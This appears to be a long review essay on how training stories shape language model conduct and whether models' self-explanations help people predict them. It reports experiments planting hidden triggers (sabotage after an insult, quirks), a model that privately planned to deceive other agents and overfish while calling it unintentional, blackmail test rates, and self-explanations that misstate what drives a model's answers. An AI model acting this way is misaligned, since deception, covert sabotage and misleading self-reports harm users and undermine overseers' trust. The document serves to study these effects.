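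Models can also learn traits that no character puts into words. In another experiment, the researchers trained Kimi-K2.6 on 4,000 stories about two kinds of task. In some, helpers give correct advice about spreadsheets, but their body language suggests they dislike the task, as when one helper's fingers pause in mid-keystroke. In the rest, helpers comfort people, and their body language suggests they enjoy it. The researchers removed any story that stated a preference outright.

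They then asked the Assistant to choose between spreadsheet tasks and tasks that involved comforting someone. It chose spreadsheets 16% of the time, compared with 43% after training on neutral stories. When the body language in the stories suggested the opposite preferences, it chose spreadsheets 66% of the time. Training on these reversed stories also made it more likely to choose logic puzzles over requests for comforting books and films, although neither kind of task appeared in the stories.

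### Which characters have the most influence

Riedl wanted machines to imitate protagonists, but the Assistant seems to imitate characters who resemble it. *Story Imprinting* calls this the affinity effect and measures it by giving two kinds of character different quirks. For example, when told not to do something, a helpful character began talking about bees, while a dismissive one talked about crows. The researchers also trained models with the quirks swapped, in case one was easier to learn.

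After training on equal numbers of both kinds of story, the Assistant showed the helpful character's quirk in about 50% of conversations and the dismissive character's in about 10%. The gap was smaller, about 30% versus 20%, when the other character was a polite person asking for help. When the researchers instructed the Assistant to be dismissive, it mostly switched to the dismissive character's quirk, which suggests that it had learned both quirks and that its manner determined which one it showed.

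The resemblance can be one that no developer chose. The researchers wrote stories in which objects such as a cup or a sweatshirt carried the name of either an elite university or a less prestigious one. GPT-4.1 adopted the elite helpers' quirk in 49.6% of conversations and the other helpers' quirk in 21.7%. It also moved towards moral views that the elite characters defended. When they argued for putting future generations first, 54.8% of its answers to open questions took that side, compared with 27.5% when the researchers assigned the universities at random. The reason is unclear, but the Assistant may resemble graduates of elite universities because it has expert knowledge of many subjects.

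These experiments are some of the best recent support for Riedl's original idea, because they show that stories about people can shape an AI's conduct. In preliminary tests, stories about AIs did not have a significantly stronger effect than stories about people. But the affinity effect changes which stories are safe. For example, a crime novel in which the kindly family doctor turns out to be the poisoner might be a worse influence than one in which the killer is a gangster.

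No one has shown that a published novel does this. The researchers used thousands of similar machine-written stories, whereas real training data includes fiction among many other kinds of text. When they mixed the stories into text resembling ordinary pretraining data, the quirks carried over much more weakly.

### A conflict with persona selection

The bees are hard to reconcile with the idea that each training example shows what sort of character the Assistant is. Almost any competent storyteller, kind or cruel, could write a story in which a man named Alex talks about bees. P(response | request, character) is therefore about the same for every character, so the example should barely change how likely each character is to be the Assistant. Pretraining is also unlikely to have contained a type of person who talks about bees whenever someone says "don't" for later training to select.

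*Story Imprinting* offers an explanation based on the network's internal state, L, just after the trigger. Training on the stories links this state to a behaviour, such as sabotage after an insult:

L(story) → sabotage

An insult in an ordinary chat may put the network into a similar state, and the link then carries over:

L(chat) → sabotage

The behaviour appears more often when the two states are more similar. What a character did before the trigger affects this similarity, which explains why helpful characters have more influence than dismissive ones. The difference between people in the stories and an AI in the chat seems to matter less.

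Both theories hold that the network represents the Assistant in much the same way as other characters, and the affinity effect would be surprising if it did not. But if the second theory is right, we cannot predict an assistant's behavior just from knowing what sort of character it plays, because training can attach an arbitrary habit to a character that otherwise stays the same. In these experiments, the Assistant usually still identified as an AI and spoke in its normal way while it sabotaged the user.

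### What models read about their users

Companies and journalists regularly publish accounts of how people use AI, including for fraud. Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026), in *Social Priors*, tested how training on such accounts affects the way a model treats people. They wrote four sets of synthetic articles, reports and forum threads based on the same 1,625 situations, such as a researcher using an AI assistant to review a field. The sets differed in the main motive they gave users: helping others, exploiting others, pursuing legitimate goals of their own such as career advancement, or simply finishing the task. They then trained a separate copy of Qwen3-32B, another Chinese model, on each set.

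The copy trained on stories about exploitative users attributed bad intentions to 78% of harmless requests, compared with at most 2% for the other copies. Evidence about the particular user barely changed how it classified ambiguous requests. It also gave slightly less help than the original model with harmless requests but considerably more with malicious ones, so it had not simply become cautious.

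The suspicious model mostly distrusted people. In one game, the model could send part of $10 to another player, who received triple that amount and could return some of it. After seeing a record of ten exchanges in which the player had returned little, the suspicious model sent a person $0.08 on average, but it sent $7.19 when a random device with the same record decided how much to return. The copy trained on stories about kind users still sent a person about $4.30 after that record, which may be too trusting.

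In another game, five agents shared a lake with 100 tons of fish. The remaining stock doubled each month, up to 100 tons, so if each agent caught 10 tons, the 50 left would refill the lake. Groups of five ordinary models fished sustainably for the full 12 months. When the researchers replaced one of them with the suspicious model, all 15 groups exhausted the lake early. That model caught 23.3 tons on average in the first month, and in every run it planned to mislead the others. In one run, it privately chose to exceed its agreed limit by just enough to look like a mistake, then told the others that its overfishing was "unintentional and not a pattern".

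Kumar and colleagues also trained a copy on some of Tice and colleagues' documents about misbehaving AIs. It did not adopt the same view of users, and 5 of the 15 groups that included it lasted the full 12 months. A model's view of people therefore seems to affect its conduct separately from its view of AI. This is a problem for Riedl's proposal, because fiction is full of people who deceive and exploit one another. A model could learn polite behavior from fiction and still conclude that its users have bad intentions.

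### Anthropic's case for humanlike values

Claude's constitution gives several reasons for wanting an AI to have values that people would recognise. Anthropic expects Claude's reasoning to draw on human concepts because people wrote so much of its training text, and thinks that encouraging some humanlike qualities "may be actively desirable". Anthropic generally prefers good judgement to strict rules, since rules can't anticipate every situation. In ethics, it wants Claude to draw on the whole of human practice, including people's intuitions and debates, without first having to define goodness.

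The company also worries that training Claude on a narrow behavior could have broader effects. If Claude learned always to recommend professional help in emotional conversations, even when this did not help the person, it might conclude that it cares more about protecting itself than about the people it talks to. Marks and colleagues reason similarly, and one of them, Olah, also worked on the constitution.

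Riedl had also turned to human culture for values that nobody could list by hand. But he spoke of an AI adopting the values of a particular society, whereas Anthropic hopes for conduct that people from many ethical traditions would find sensible. Existing fiction may also be too narrow a source. Marks and colleagues note that some traits an AI may need, such as calm acceptance of a shutdown or the ability to work with many copies of itself, rarely appear in it, so someone would first have to write stories that show them.

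The two also differ on predictability. Riedl hoped that familiar norms would make a machine easier to understand. Anthropic accepts that relying on judgement comes "at some expense of predictability, transparency, and evaluability", so it keeps a few fixed rules for cases where mistakes would be especially serious. It still expects a stable character to make Claude more predictable, and it asks Claude to try to predict its own behaviour accurately when people ask.

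### What an observer would expect

These studies measured how the models behaved, and none tested whether people understood them. The results therefore bear on comprehension only indirectly. If people assume that an assistant won't blackmail anyone, training that cuts blackmail from 65% to 19% of tests makes that assumption right more often. Premise 4 holds to that extent, and holds better when the training includes reasons for good conduct.

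The sabotage stories had the opposite effect, which an observer could easily have missed. The 100-story model gave no harmful advice in any of its 720 conversations with polite users. Someone who read them all would reasonably have expected good advice after an insult too, but would have been wrong about one time in six. They would also not have known that the advice depended on the user's manners as well as the problem.

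Sabotage after an insult is not alien, since resentful people do much the same. A user who knew about the stories would easily understand it. But the Assistant stayed friendly, which gave no warning of the sabotage. The talk of bees would baffle anyone who had not seen the training data.

Publishing the stories would not reliably expose the sabotage. A person who read 50 of the 6,000 at random would have about a 43% chance of missing all 100 that contained it. A reader who found one would still have to realise that a story about two people could change how an AI treats its users. Insulting the assistant and checking its advice would be quicker, but a single attempt would usually reveal nothing. Few people would think to try this unless they already suspected the trigger.

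## Explanations modelled on the reasons people give

A person who gets odd advice from an assistant can ask why. Premise 5 of Riedl's argument is that a machine can answer such questions in terms lay people understand, and Riedl recommended modelling the answers on what a person would say. Psychologists and philosophers have studied the reasons people give in some detail.

### Reasons, contrasts and tact

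People mostly explain an intentional act by giving the reasons for it. Malle (2005), in *Folk Theory of Mind*, put the share at about 80%. Like Hutto, Malle takes reasons to be mainly beliefs and desires, and the beliefs don't have to be true. "She thought she was late for her class" explains why a woman rushed off even if she had plenty of time. But the reasons must make the act sensible, and listeners rely on this to fill in what the speaker leaves out. The speaker doesn't need to add that the woman wanted to be on time, or that she expected rushing to help.

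Some true explanations of an act are not the person's reasons for it. Suppose Jessie, who has a tyrannical personality, punishes her son for breaking a window. Knobe and Malle point out that she may well have thought about the window, but she certainly did not think "I am a tyrant; therefore I should punish my son". Her personality is part of the causal history of her reasons, the background that led her to have them.

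People also select which causes to mention. Miller (2017) thought AI researchers mostly relied on their own intuitions about what makes a good explanation. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, his survey for them of more than 250 publications on the subject, concluded that people explain why one thing happened rather than another. If someone asks why Elizabeth opened the door, "because she was hot" is a good answer if they expected her to leave it shut. It is a poor answer if they expected her to turn on the air conditioning, since being hot would explain that too. Explaining a difference requires much less information than listing every cause. A program that sorts pictures of small creatures could explain that it chose "spider" over "beetle" because the animal has eight legs, without mentioning eyes or wings.

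Miller also found that people are more satisfied by explanations that cite causes than by ones that cite probabilities, and that speakers fit their explanations to the listener. This can include the listener's feelings. In *Empathy in Explanation*, Collins, Chandra and colleagues (2025) asked people to play a doctor whose dying patient wants to know what caused the disease. The possible causes were a virus and heavy drinking in youth. About half of the participants said they took the patient's temperament into account. When both causes were present, these participants tended to tell an insecure patient only about the virus. This was true, but the patient could wrongly conclude that drinking had played no part. A machine that learned from people how to explain itself might pick up this kind of tact too.

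### An answer in expected rewards

A program trained by reinforcement learning could give a very different kind of explanation. One common method, Q-learning, gives each action *a* that is available in a situation *s* a number called its Q-value. This is the total future reward to expect if the program takes that action and then chooses the best action at every later step:

Q(s, a) = expected value of [r + γ × max Q(s′, a′)]

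Here *r* is the immediate reward, *s′* is the situation that follows, and the maximum is over the actions *a′* available in *s′*. The number γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

In the arcade game Frogger, a frog has to cross a busy road and then a river, where it hops from log to log. Suppose a program playing the game earns 10 points when the frog reaches the far bank, the discount factor γ is 0.9, and the frog is three hops away with nothing in its path. The last hop is worth 10, the one before it 9, and the one before that 8.1. A sideways hop would waste a turn, so it is worth 0.9 × 8.1, or about 7.3. The program moves the frog forward because 8.1 is more than 7.3.

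This explanation is correct and compares the move with an alternative. But it doesn't mention the road, the logs or the far bank, so a lay person learns almost nothing about which parts of the situation mattered. A similar explanation is that an action had the lowest cost. Miller treats this as a causal history rather than a reason, because a tendency to minimise cost is like a personality trait of the system. It is like explaining Jessie's behaviour by calling her a tyrant.

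In an early test, *Rationalization* (Ehsan, Harrison and colleagues, 2017) asked 53 people to imagine that their survival depended on robots fetching food across dangerous ground. They watched videos of three robots that moved identically. One gave humanlike reasons, another only announced its moves ("I will move right"), and the third displayed numerical values. The robot that gave reasons was most often ranked first for satisfaction, and the one that displayed numbers was most often ranked last. One participant said that the robot that gave reasons "felt like a friend rather than a robot".

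Riedl was one of the researchers, and the result fits his hypothesis, but bare numbers are a weak comparison. None of the robots gave an accurate explanation in plain words, such as "I never go within one square of a boulder". The study therefore can't show whether people liked the first robot's reasons because they were humanlike or simply because they explained something in sentences.

### Teaching a network to talk like a player

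The system in that study had learned from sentences that the researchers partly generated with a set of rules. In *Automated Rationale Generation*, Ehsan, Tambwekar and colleagues (2019) trained a new system entirely on what people said while they played Frogger.

1. Sixty people played a modified version of the game. After each move the game paused for ten seconds, a microphone came on, and the player explained the move aloud.
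2. Software transcribed the speech. Players could correct the text straight away, and again when they reviewed the whole game at the end. This produced over 2,000 pairs of an action and an explanation.
3. A program turned each game position into a row of symbols that stood for the objects on the grid. It added the frog's position, its latest move and the number of lives left.
4. The researchers trained an encoder-decoder network, a design common in machine translation, on these pairs. The encoder converts the symbols into lists of numbers, and the decoder uses these to write a sentence one word at a time. An attention mechanism lets it give more weight to the parts of the input that matter most for the output.

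The network thus translates a sequence of symbols into a sequence of words:

(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) → (y₁, y₂, …, yₘ)

The result is a rationale for the move. The input contains the position and the move, but not the Q-values or other calculations that led an agent to choose it.

Ehsan and colleagues built two versions. One received only a 7-by-7 window of squares around the frog, which was also all that a Q-learning agent needed to play well. The other received the whole board. While training this second version, they replaced about a fifth of the squares with dummy values to keep the network from learning accidental patterns.

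For the same leftward move, the window version produced "I move to the left so I can jump onto the next log." The whole-board version produced a rationale that included "the logs and top or not going to reach me in time", followed by when the frog would jump off. The odd wording presumably comes from speech-recognition errors that the players never corrected. Still, the second rationale covers more of the scene and appears to extend further into the future.

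### Two studies of what people prefer

In the first study, 128 people watched five short videos of the frog making a move, each shown with three rationales. The network generated one, and another was chosen at random from the players' explanations. The third was a player's explanation that three researchers had agreed was the best for that move. Half the participants saw rationales from the window version and half from the whole-board version.

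Participants rated on a five-point scale how much they agreed that each rationale made them confident in the character's ability, looked human-made, adequately justified the move, and helped them understand why the agent behaved as it did. Explanations from both versions of the network scored significantly higher than the random ones on all four measures, and the best human explanations scored higher still.

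Random explanations are a weak baseline, as Ehsan and colleagues acknowledge, because a random sentence may refer to a log when the frog is in traffic. The results show that the network's sentences usually suited the scene. Ratings of human-likeness are harder to interpret because some people took spelling mistakes as a sign of a human author, while others thought only a human could write without mistakes.

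In a second study, 65 new participants compared the two versions directly. They said which style gave them more confidence in the agent, and which they would want from a companion robot that had made a mistake or done something unexpected but not wrong.

| Question | Preferred the window version | Preferred the whole-board version |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the agent | 15 | 48 |
| Explaining a failure | 17 | 46 |
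| Explaining unexpected behaviour | 18 | 45 |

All three differences were statistically significant. Participants said the whole-board rationales were more detailed and seemed to reflect planning further ahead, and many forgave their clumsy grammar for this reason. The minority who preferred the window version liked its simplicity, and some thought a single step would make it easier to find out what had gone wrong.

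### A person's moves with a machine's explanations

These studies measure perceived understanding. Participants did not have to predict the frog's next move or say whether it would have moved differently without a certain car. Some judged how understandable a rationale was by whether they would have given the same reasons themselves. A rationale can pass that test even if the agent had no such reasons.

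A more basic problem with using the results as evidence about AI is that human players made the moves in the videos. The researchers fed these moves into the network to produce the rationales. Many of the rationales may therefore have been roughly true, since a person who hopped left may well have wanted to reach the next log. But the participants can't have come to understand an AI's choices from them, because no AI chose the moves.

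This also affects how to interpret the preference for the whole-board version. Ehsan and Riedl (2020), in *Human-centered Explainable AI*, wrote that the window version "accurately reflects what the agent is considering", and that they expected the whole-board version to use information that the agent ignores. A human player looks at the whole screen, so the longer, whole-board rationales may also have been more accurate for the moves in the videos, but they could easily be wrong for the trained agent.

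The window extends three squares from the frog in each direction, so the agent has no information about a log five rows ahead. Suppose the network generates the explanation that the agent waited because of that log. A user who believes this will expect the agent to stop waiting if the log disappears, but the agent will still wait.

Mistakes like this would matter most when participants wanted detail. One participant preferred the whole-board style after a failure because "I could then fix a problem within that reasoning". If the rationale describes reasoning that never took place, the user will try to fix the wrong thing.

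More recent evidence has a similar gap. *People attribute purpose to autonomous vehicles when explaining their behavior* (2025) reports how people explained a car's behaviour in 14 driving scenarios and rated such explanations. They rated explanations that cited a purpose higher than counterfactual ones, which describe what would have happened in other circumstances. It made no difference whether a person or a machine was driving.

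A purpose explanation might be that the car slowed down to let a cyclist pass, and a counterfactual one that it would have kept its speed if the cyclist had not been there. People's preference for the purpose explanation supports Riedl's view that lay people like machines to be described in the terms they use for one another. However, the counterfactual explanation is a direct statement of what the car's behaviour depended on, which is half of what comprehension requires, so people may not learn the most from the explanation they like best.

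### A plausible story about an opaque system

In Miller's terms, a justification explains why a decision is good but does not necessarily describe how the system made it. Rationales are close to justifications, so a sceptic could say that they offer a plausible story about a system that remains as opaque as before. Suppose one agent moves right to avoid a car, and another moves right because a flaw in its training makes it do so whenever it has two lives left. If both are in the same position with two lives left, the network that generates the rationales receives the same input for each, so it cannot tell them apart and could explain both moves as avoiding the car.

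Ehsan and colleagues acknowledged that rationales do not necessarily reveal the true decision process, and they dropped their earlier word "rationalization" partly because it can suggest making excuses. They defend rationales by arguing that people explain themselves in much the same way. *Rationalization* notes that people are sometimes not fully conscious of why they acted and make up a plausible explanation when pressed. Others still accept such explanations as giving "some lay insight into the mind of the other". Where accuracy matters more, developers can supplement the rationale with deeper technical explanations.

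In *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, the philosopher John Zerilli (2022) makes a stronger case for explanations of this kind. He places humans in the same class as the most complex machine learning systems, whose operations nobody can follow step by step. Yet when a judge gives a lenient sentence because she believed the offender was remorseful, people can assess her decision without knowing about her neurons. Zerilli argues that people can often judge whether an automated decision is justified from an explanation in terms of beliefs and desires, but only if the explanation also lets them track the system's behaviour.

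The judge's explanation meets this condition if she is harsher on the next offender, who shows no remorse. The Frogger studies did not check whether the rationales met it. For instance, they could have asked participants to predict what the frog would do without the car, then removed the car to check.

The comparison with people also leaves out why listeners are entitled to accept one another's explanations. Malle observes that people expect other minds to be roughly like their own, and use their own minds to work out what others are thinking. Suppose a guest leaves a party at ten and says that she has an early train. She may be wrong about her own reason, and have left because she was bored. But her friends know that early trains do make people leave parties, because they would leave too. Even if her explanation is false about that evening, it can still be a good guide to what she will do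 before her next early train. Friends who share her culture also know that an early train is a polite excuse, and can discount it.

A rationale for a machine's action has much less to support it. The network learned from 60 people, so its sentences are a guide to how people play Frogger. One reason *Rationalization* gives for choosing the game is that reinforcement learning does not learn to play it as humans do. A rationale that is generally true of the players may therefore not be true of the agent, and users have no experience of being such an agent to help them judge when to doubt it.

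The details that listeners fill in are even less reliable. One rationale for a backward move was "I had to move back so that I do not fall off." If a person said this, listeners could infer that the person wanted to survive and had some understanding of falling, so they could expect the same caution at the edge of a cliff. An agent trained only on Frogger may have just a low Q-value for one square, and would need new training before it could avoid a cliff in another game.

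People can also question one another. If the guest's friends find out that there are no trains the next morning, they can ask her again, and she may feel obliged to give a better answer. Ehsan and colleagues list it as a limitation that users of their system could not challenge a rationale or ask for a different one. Even if they could, the system's replies would not affect how the agent plays, whereas people often try to live up to what they have said about themselves.

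Adding a deeper explanation is a sensible precaution, but it only helps users who want one. Miller notes that people mostly ask for explanations when something seems abnormal or unexpected. A convincing rationale makes the behaviour seem normal, which removes the main reason to look further. Users who do look may find only a table of Q-values, which the rationale was meant to save them from having to read.

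Some AI programs can give humanlike reasons without inventing them. Miller points out that these programs store explicit beliefs, desires and intentions and use them to choose their actions. He describes three algorithms that draw explanations from such a program: one gives the goal that the action serves, another the condition that made the action possible, and the third the action that comes next. People preferred different explanations in different circumstances. When such a program reports that it fetched a ladder because it wanted to reach the roof, the report can describe the goal the program actually used.

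A language model stores no such list of beliefs and goals to read out. The same network both chooses the assistant's action and writes the explanation, so the two might be more closely connected than in Frogger, where a separate network supplied the words. But a model trained on human writing has learned what people usually say when asked why they did something, and it could produce a convincing reason even if that reason had nothing to do with its action.

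## Whether a model's explanations help others predict it

Even an invented reason could help people predict what a language model will do next. Premise 5 supports Riedl's conclusion only if people who have read a model's explanations predict the model better than people who haven't. Researchers can test this without looking inside the model.

### The counterfactual prediction test

In the counterfactual prediction test, an observer sees a question and the model's answer. The researchers then change the question and ask the observer to predict the model's new answer. They collect predictions made with and without the model's explanation of its first answer, then ask the model the changed question and count how often each set of predictions was right.

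Suppose a model predicts heart disease in a man of 65, and the changed question describes the same man at 45. An observer should expect a different answer if the model's explanation gave his age as the main reason, but the same answer if it gave his chest pain. The test directly measures whether people can predict the model's answers in new cases, and partly measures whether they know what those answers depend on, especially when the researchers change only one feature.

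Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, ran early tests of this kind with people, using five methods of explaining programs that classify text or tables of data. They found clear evidence of a benefit in very few cases. Participants' ratings of the explanations also did not predict how much the explanations helped. High ratings like those in the Frogger studies are therefore weak evidence that people could predict what the agent would do.

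*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) evaluated the explanations that language models write for their own answers on two qualities, generality and precision. A general explanation lets an observer predict the model's answers to other questions, and a precise one leads to predictions that are correct. For example, "this film is too violent for a child of six" is fairly general because it covers other violent films, but it is imprecise if the model then recommends a violent cartoon for a six-year-old.

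An observer might have made the right predictions anyway, as with Dennett's lectern. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, allowed for this by measuring the normalised simulatability gain:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 70% to 79%, the gain is 0.09 / 0.30 = 0.30, so the explanation removed 30% of the observer's errors. A rise from 90% to 99% is also nine points, but the gain is 0.09 / 0.10 = 0.90 because there were fewer errors to remove. A gain of zero means the explanation did not change accuracy, and a negative gain means the observer would have done better without it.

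### Twenty-eight people predict a robot

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, gave the test to 28 student volunteers, most of whom used language models often. The students had to predict the answers of a "robot", which was really GPT-4. Hong and Roth chose 50 yes-or-no questions and changed each one in seven ways. Language models wrote three of the new versions of each question, and the other four each had a particular kind of change, such as "all" replaced with "some".

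The students made predictions first without explanations and then with them. They had to answer yes or no each time, so random guessing would have been right about half the time.

| Change to the question | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Background facts added | 76% | 82% |
| Key term replaced | 76% | 80% |
| Quantity or degree changed | 82% | 84% |
| Underlying condition reversed | 36% | 40% |
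| New question by GPT-3.5 | 56% | 54% |
| New question by GPT-4 | 46% | 47% |
| New question by Llama 3.3 | 58% | 58% |
| All changes | 61.4% | 63.4% |

The explanations removed only about 5% of the students' errors, but their average confidence that they could work out the robot's answer rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

One of the questions shows how an explanation can give sensible reasons but fail to help because it doesn't indicate which of them mattered. The robot said that Dustin Hoffman's Oscars could not replace the pins in a bowling alley. It explained that Oscars have a different purpose, shape and weight, and that the game would probably damage them. In the changed question, someone had altered the Oscars to match the size, shape and weight of bowling pins. A reader who thinks shape and weight decided the first answer will now predict "yes", while one who thinks purpose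 or damage decided it will predict "no".

Explanations helped most when they stated a criterion that also applied to the new question. But they could distract people. One student read an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and relied on that comparison to predict, wrongly, how the robot would judge police officers.

Hong and Roth conclude that explanations help people predict a model, but a rise of two points is weak support. The explanations always came in the second phase, so practice may have contributed to the rise in accuracy and confidence. The study was also small, as they acknowledge, and GPT-4 is now an old model.

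They also ran the test with two language models as observers, and the explanations seemed to help them much more than they helped the students. Accuracy rose by about 30 points for the weaker model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, and by about 15 points for the stronger one, GPT-4.1. However, the models, unlike the students, could decline to guess, and Hong and Roth counted this as a wrong answer. In one typical condition, the weaker model guessed on 57% of questions without explanations and on 91% with them, which raised its overall accuracy from 48% to 81%. When it did guess, it was right 84% of the time without explanations and 88% with them. So its accuracy rose mostly because it guessed more often.

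Machine observers are also an unreliable substitute for people. On the questions both judged, a model's predictions matched the students' only about 60% of the time.

### Eighteen models and seven thousand cases

Mayne and colleagues used only language models as observers, but tested far more models and cases. Eighteen models answered questions from seven datasets and explained their answers. The questions included whether a patient has heart disease, whether an employee will soon leave the company, and whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash. Five language models, four of them among the 18, then tried to predict the 18 models' answers to 7,000 changed questions.

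The choice of changed questions matters. Suppose a model says that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea because the hummingbird weighs two grams and the pea weighs one. If it is then asked whether a pea weighs as much as a dollar bill, the observer mostly has to guess what the model knows about dollar bills. Automatic edits can also produce impossible cases, such as a woman in her thirties who went through menopause after 40. Mayne and colleagues avoided such cases in six of the seven collections by choosing another record from the same data that differed in at most two features.

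Explanations from all 18 models improved the predictions, with gains from 0.11 to 0.37. The table gives a few examples. Its last column shows how often all five observers were wrong after reading the explanation.

| Model | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | Gain | All five observers wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 0.11 | 15.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0% | 81.1% | 0.35 | 6.2% |
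| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 0.35 | 7.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 0.28 | 6.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 0.28 | 7.8% |

Mayne and colleagues call the cases in the last column highly misleading and report that they make up 5% to 15% of cases across models. The label may be too strong, because the observers could also have been wrong before they read the explanation. Some errors are also unavoidable if a model sometimes answers the same question differently. For Qwen 3 32B, an observer who always knew the model's most likely answer would have had a gain of 0.78. The actual gain from the explanations was 0.36, so inconsistency accounts for only part of the shortfall.

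These gains are much larger than the students' gain of 0.05, but they may not carry over to people. The machine observers often expected an answer to change when it did not. One of them made this mistake in 39% of such cases without explanations and in 20% with them. Part of the gain therefore came from correcting a habit that people may not share, since Hong and Roth's students often assumed that a similar question would get the same answer. The two most accurate observers also gained only about 5 points from the explanations, compared with 11 or 12 for the others, and nobody has tested how accurate people would be on these questions.

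### Whose explanation is it?

Mayne and colleagues tested whether any sensible explanation would have helped the observers, even if it didn't describe the model's own reasons. They replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer, such as Claude 4.5 instead of GPT-5. In every family, the models' own explanations helped observers more than the substitutes did. For the GPT-5 models, the gain was 0.36 with their own explanations and 0.32 with the substitutes.

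In one case, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that a saleswoman would soon leave her job. GPT-5.2 mainly cited her short time at the company, while Claude emphasised that her pay and position were low for her age and degree. When the question was changed to give her a higher degree and a few more years at the company, GPT-5.2 predicted that she would stay, while Claude still predicted that she would leave. All five observers predicted both models' new answers correctly when they read each model's own explanation, and got both wrong when they read the other model's.

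This suggests that a model has some information about its own reasons that an outsider lacks. But the advantage was only 2 to 4 points in most families, and the outsiders' explanations provided most of the benefit. An outsider, like the network that wrote the Frogger rationales, has no access to how the model reached its answer. The outsider's explanations may still help because language models trained on much the same writing often reach answers in similar ways.

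### A principle that failed when the sexes changed

Mayne and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 a dilemma about a self-driving car whose brakes have failed. If the car continues straight, it hits a barrier and kills the four men inside. If it swerves, it kills four women who are crossing on a red signal. The men and women have matching occupations. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, and explained that a car should not deliberately turn towards pedestrians who are not in its path.

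The changed question put the women in the car and the men on the crossing. An observer who believed the explanation would predict that GPT-5.2 would again choose for the car to continue, because swerving would still mean turning towards pedestrians. But GPT-5.2 chose to swerve. Claude Opus 4.5 made the same two choices, and had also explained its first by a principle against actively causing harm.

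In both versions, the models chose the option that killed the men and spared the women. These choices fit a rule to save women first, though one pair of questions can't establish that the models were following it. That rule and the one the models gave are both familiar human norms, so an observer who knows the culture well can understand either but can't tell from the explanation which one decides the answer.

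Averaged across all 18 models, explanations helped least with these moral dilemmas, where the gain was 0.06, and most with questions about diabetes, where it was 0.43. Gemma 3 12B's explanations made the observers considerably worse at predicting it on the dilemmas, with a gain of −0.30. The dilemmas are not exactly comparable with the other questions, because Mayne and colleagues constructed them differently. The result is still awkward for a proposal that relies on shared norms, since the explanations for the dilemmas were the most likely to appeal to moral principles.

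The explanations don't seem to have been misleading specifically about prejudice. In the questions about income, for instance, changes to a person's education and occupation were especially likely to produce highly misleading explanations, but changes to race, sex or age were not. There were exceptions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted a high income for a white, never-married executive without mentioning her race or marital status, but changed its answer when the woman was black and divorced.

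### Making explanations and behaviour agree

If a model's explanation doesn't match its behaviour, developers can change either one. In *Self-CTRL*, Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026) tried both with Llama 3.1 8B, a fairly small model.

Pres and colleagues first tested whether a model can learn to report facts about its own behaviour. They trained the model to imitate 100 named coins, each with its own probability of landing heads. For half of the coins, the model saw only sequences of flips. It could then imitate these coins reasonably well but couldn't state their probabilities. They next used 40 of these coins to reward the model for stating probabilities that fitted its own flips. They tested it on the remaining 10 with R², a score that is 1 for perfect statements and 0 for statements no better than giving the average probability every time. The score rose from 0.24 to 0.64, so the model's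 improvement at reporting on itself extended beyond the coins it practised on.

In the second experiment, the researchers asked the model to state in two or three sentences how it handles a category of request it might refuse, and separately gave it requests from that category. Before training, its stated rule was not to promote discrimination. But when a user asked it to read applicants' statements for "cultural fit" and point out minority applicants who might struggle, it offered to help.

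Pres and colleagues used eight copies of the model as judges, each told to favour a different moral outlook, and rewarded agreement between rule and response. Explanation training changed the model's rules to fit its behaviour, and behaviour training did the reverse. After behaviour training, the model declined to assess the applicants. After explanation training, it still offered to help, but its rule now prohibited only things like instructions for suicide or illegal explosives.

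Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, audited each rule by writing requests that the tested model should refuse if the rule was accurate. The tested model refused 36% of these before training, 92% after explanation training and 62% after behaviour training. Part of the rise to 92% probably came from easier requests. If a rule forbids only serious crimes, Gemini will write requests about serious crimes, which most assistants refuse.

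A second test avoids this problem by using the same 400 borderline requests with and without the rule. The auditor predicted whether the model would refuse each one. The last column below is calculated from the other two, assuming that both come from the same set of predictions.

| Training | Accuracy without rule | Gain from rule | Implied accuracy with rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0% | −0.09 | 71% |
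| Explanation training | 73.2% | 0.81 | 95% |
| Behaviour training | 78.5% | −0.29 | 72% |

Explanation training helped this auditor predict the model, but it also made the model's explanations less like those a person would give. When the researchers asked how it handled requests about human control over AI, for example, the trained model answered that it would not give instructions for hacking credit card systems. Such rules led to much better predictions than the ordinary-sounding ones they replaced, perhaps because the auditor could infer from them that the model would help with almost anything less serious.

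Without safeguards, models trained with this method also drifted towards rules such as "be safe", which are hard to contradict but predict very little. Qwen3-8B refused so few requests that the training taught it little about when it would refuse, and its explanations hardly improved. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Hase and Potts, 2026) rewarded models for written reasoning that helped another model predict their answers, but the other model's accuracy rose by only about 2 points when questions were changed in general ways.

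### Behaviour that needs less explaining

Behaviour training made the model easier to predict without any explanation, as accuracy without the rule rose from 73.0% to 78.5%. Normalised gain can hide this kind of improvement. Suppose, for illustration, that an observer who reads the explanation is right 84% of the time both before and after training:

Before: (0.84 − 0.73) / (1 − 0.73) = 0.11 / 0.27 ≈ 0.41

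After: (0.84 − 0.785) / (1 − 0.785) = 0.055 / 0.215 ≈ 0.26

The gain falls by more than a third, although people predict the model as well as before with the explanation and better than before without it. If accuracy with the explanation had risen to 85%, the gain would still have fallen, to about 0.30. The gain measures how much an explanation adds to what an observer can already predict, so it tends to fall as behaviour becomes more predictable.

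Pres and colleagues say this partly explains why behaviour training scored so badly. It can't be the whole explanation, because the gain was negative. The auditor predicted the model correctly 78.5% of the time without the model's stated rule and only about 72% of the time with it, so the rule was misleading.

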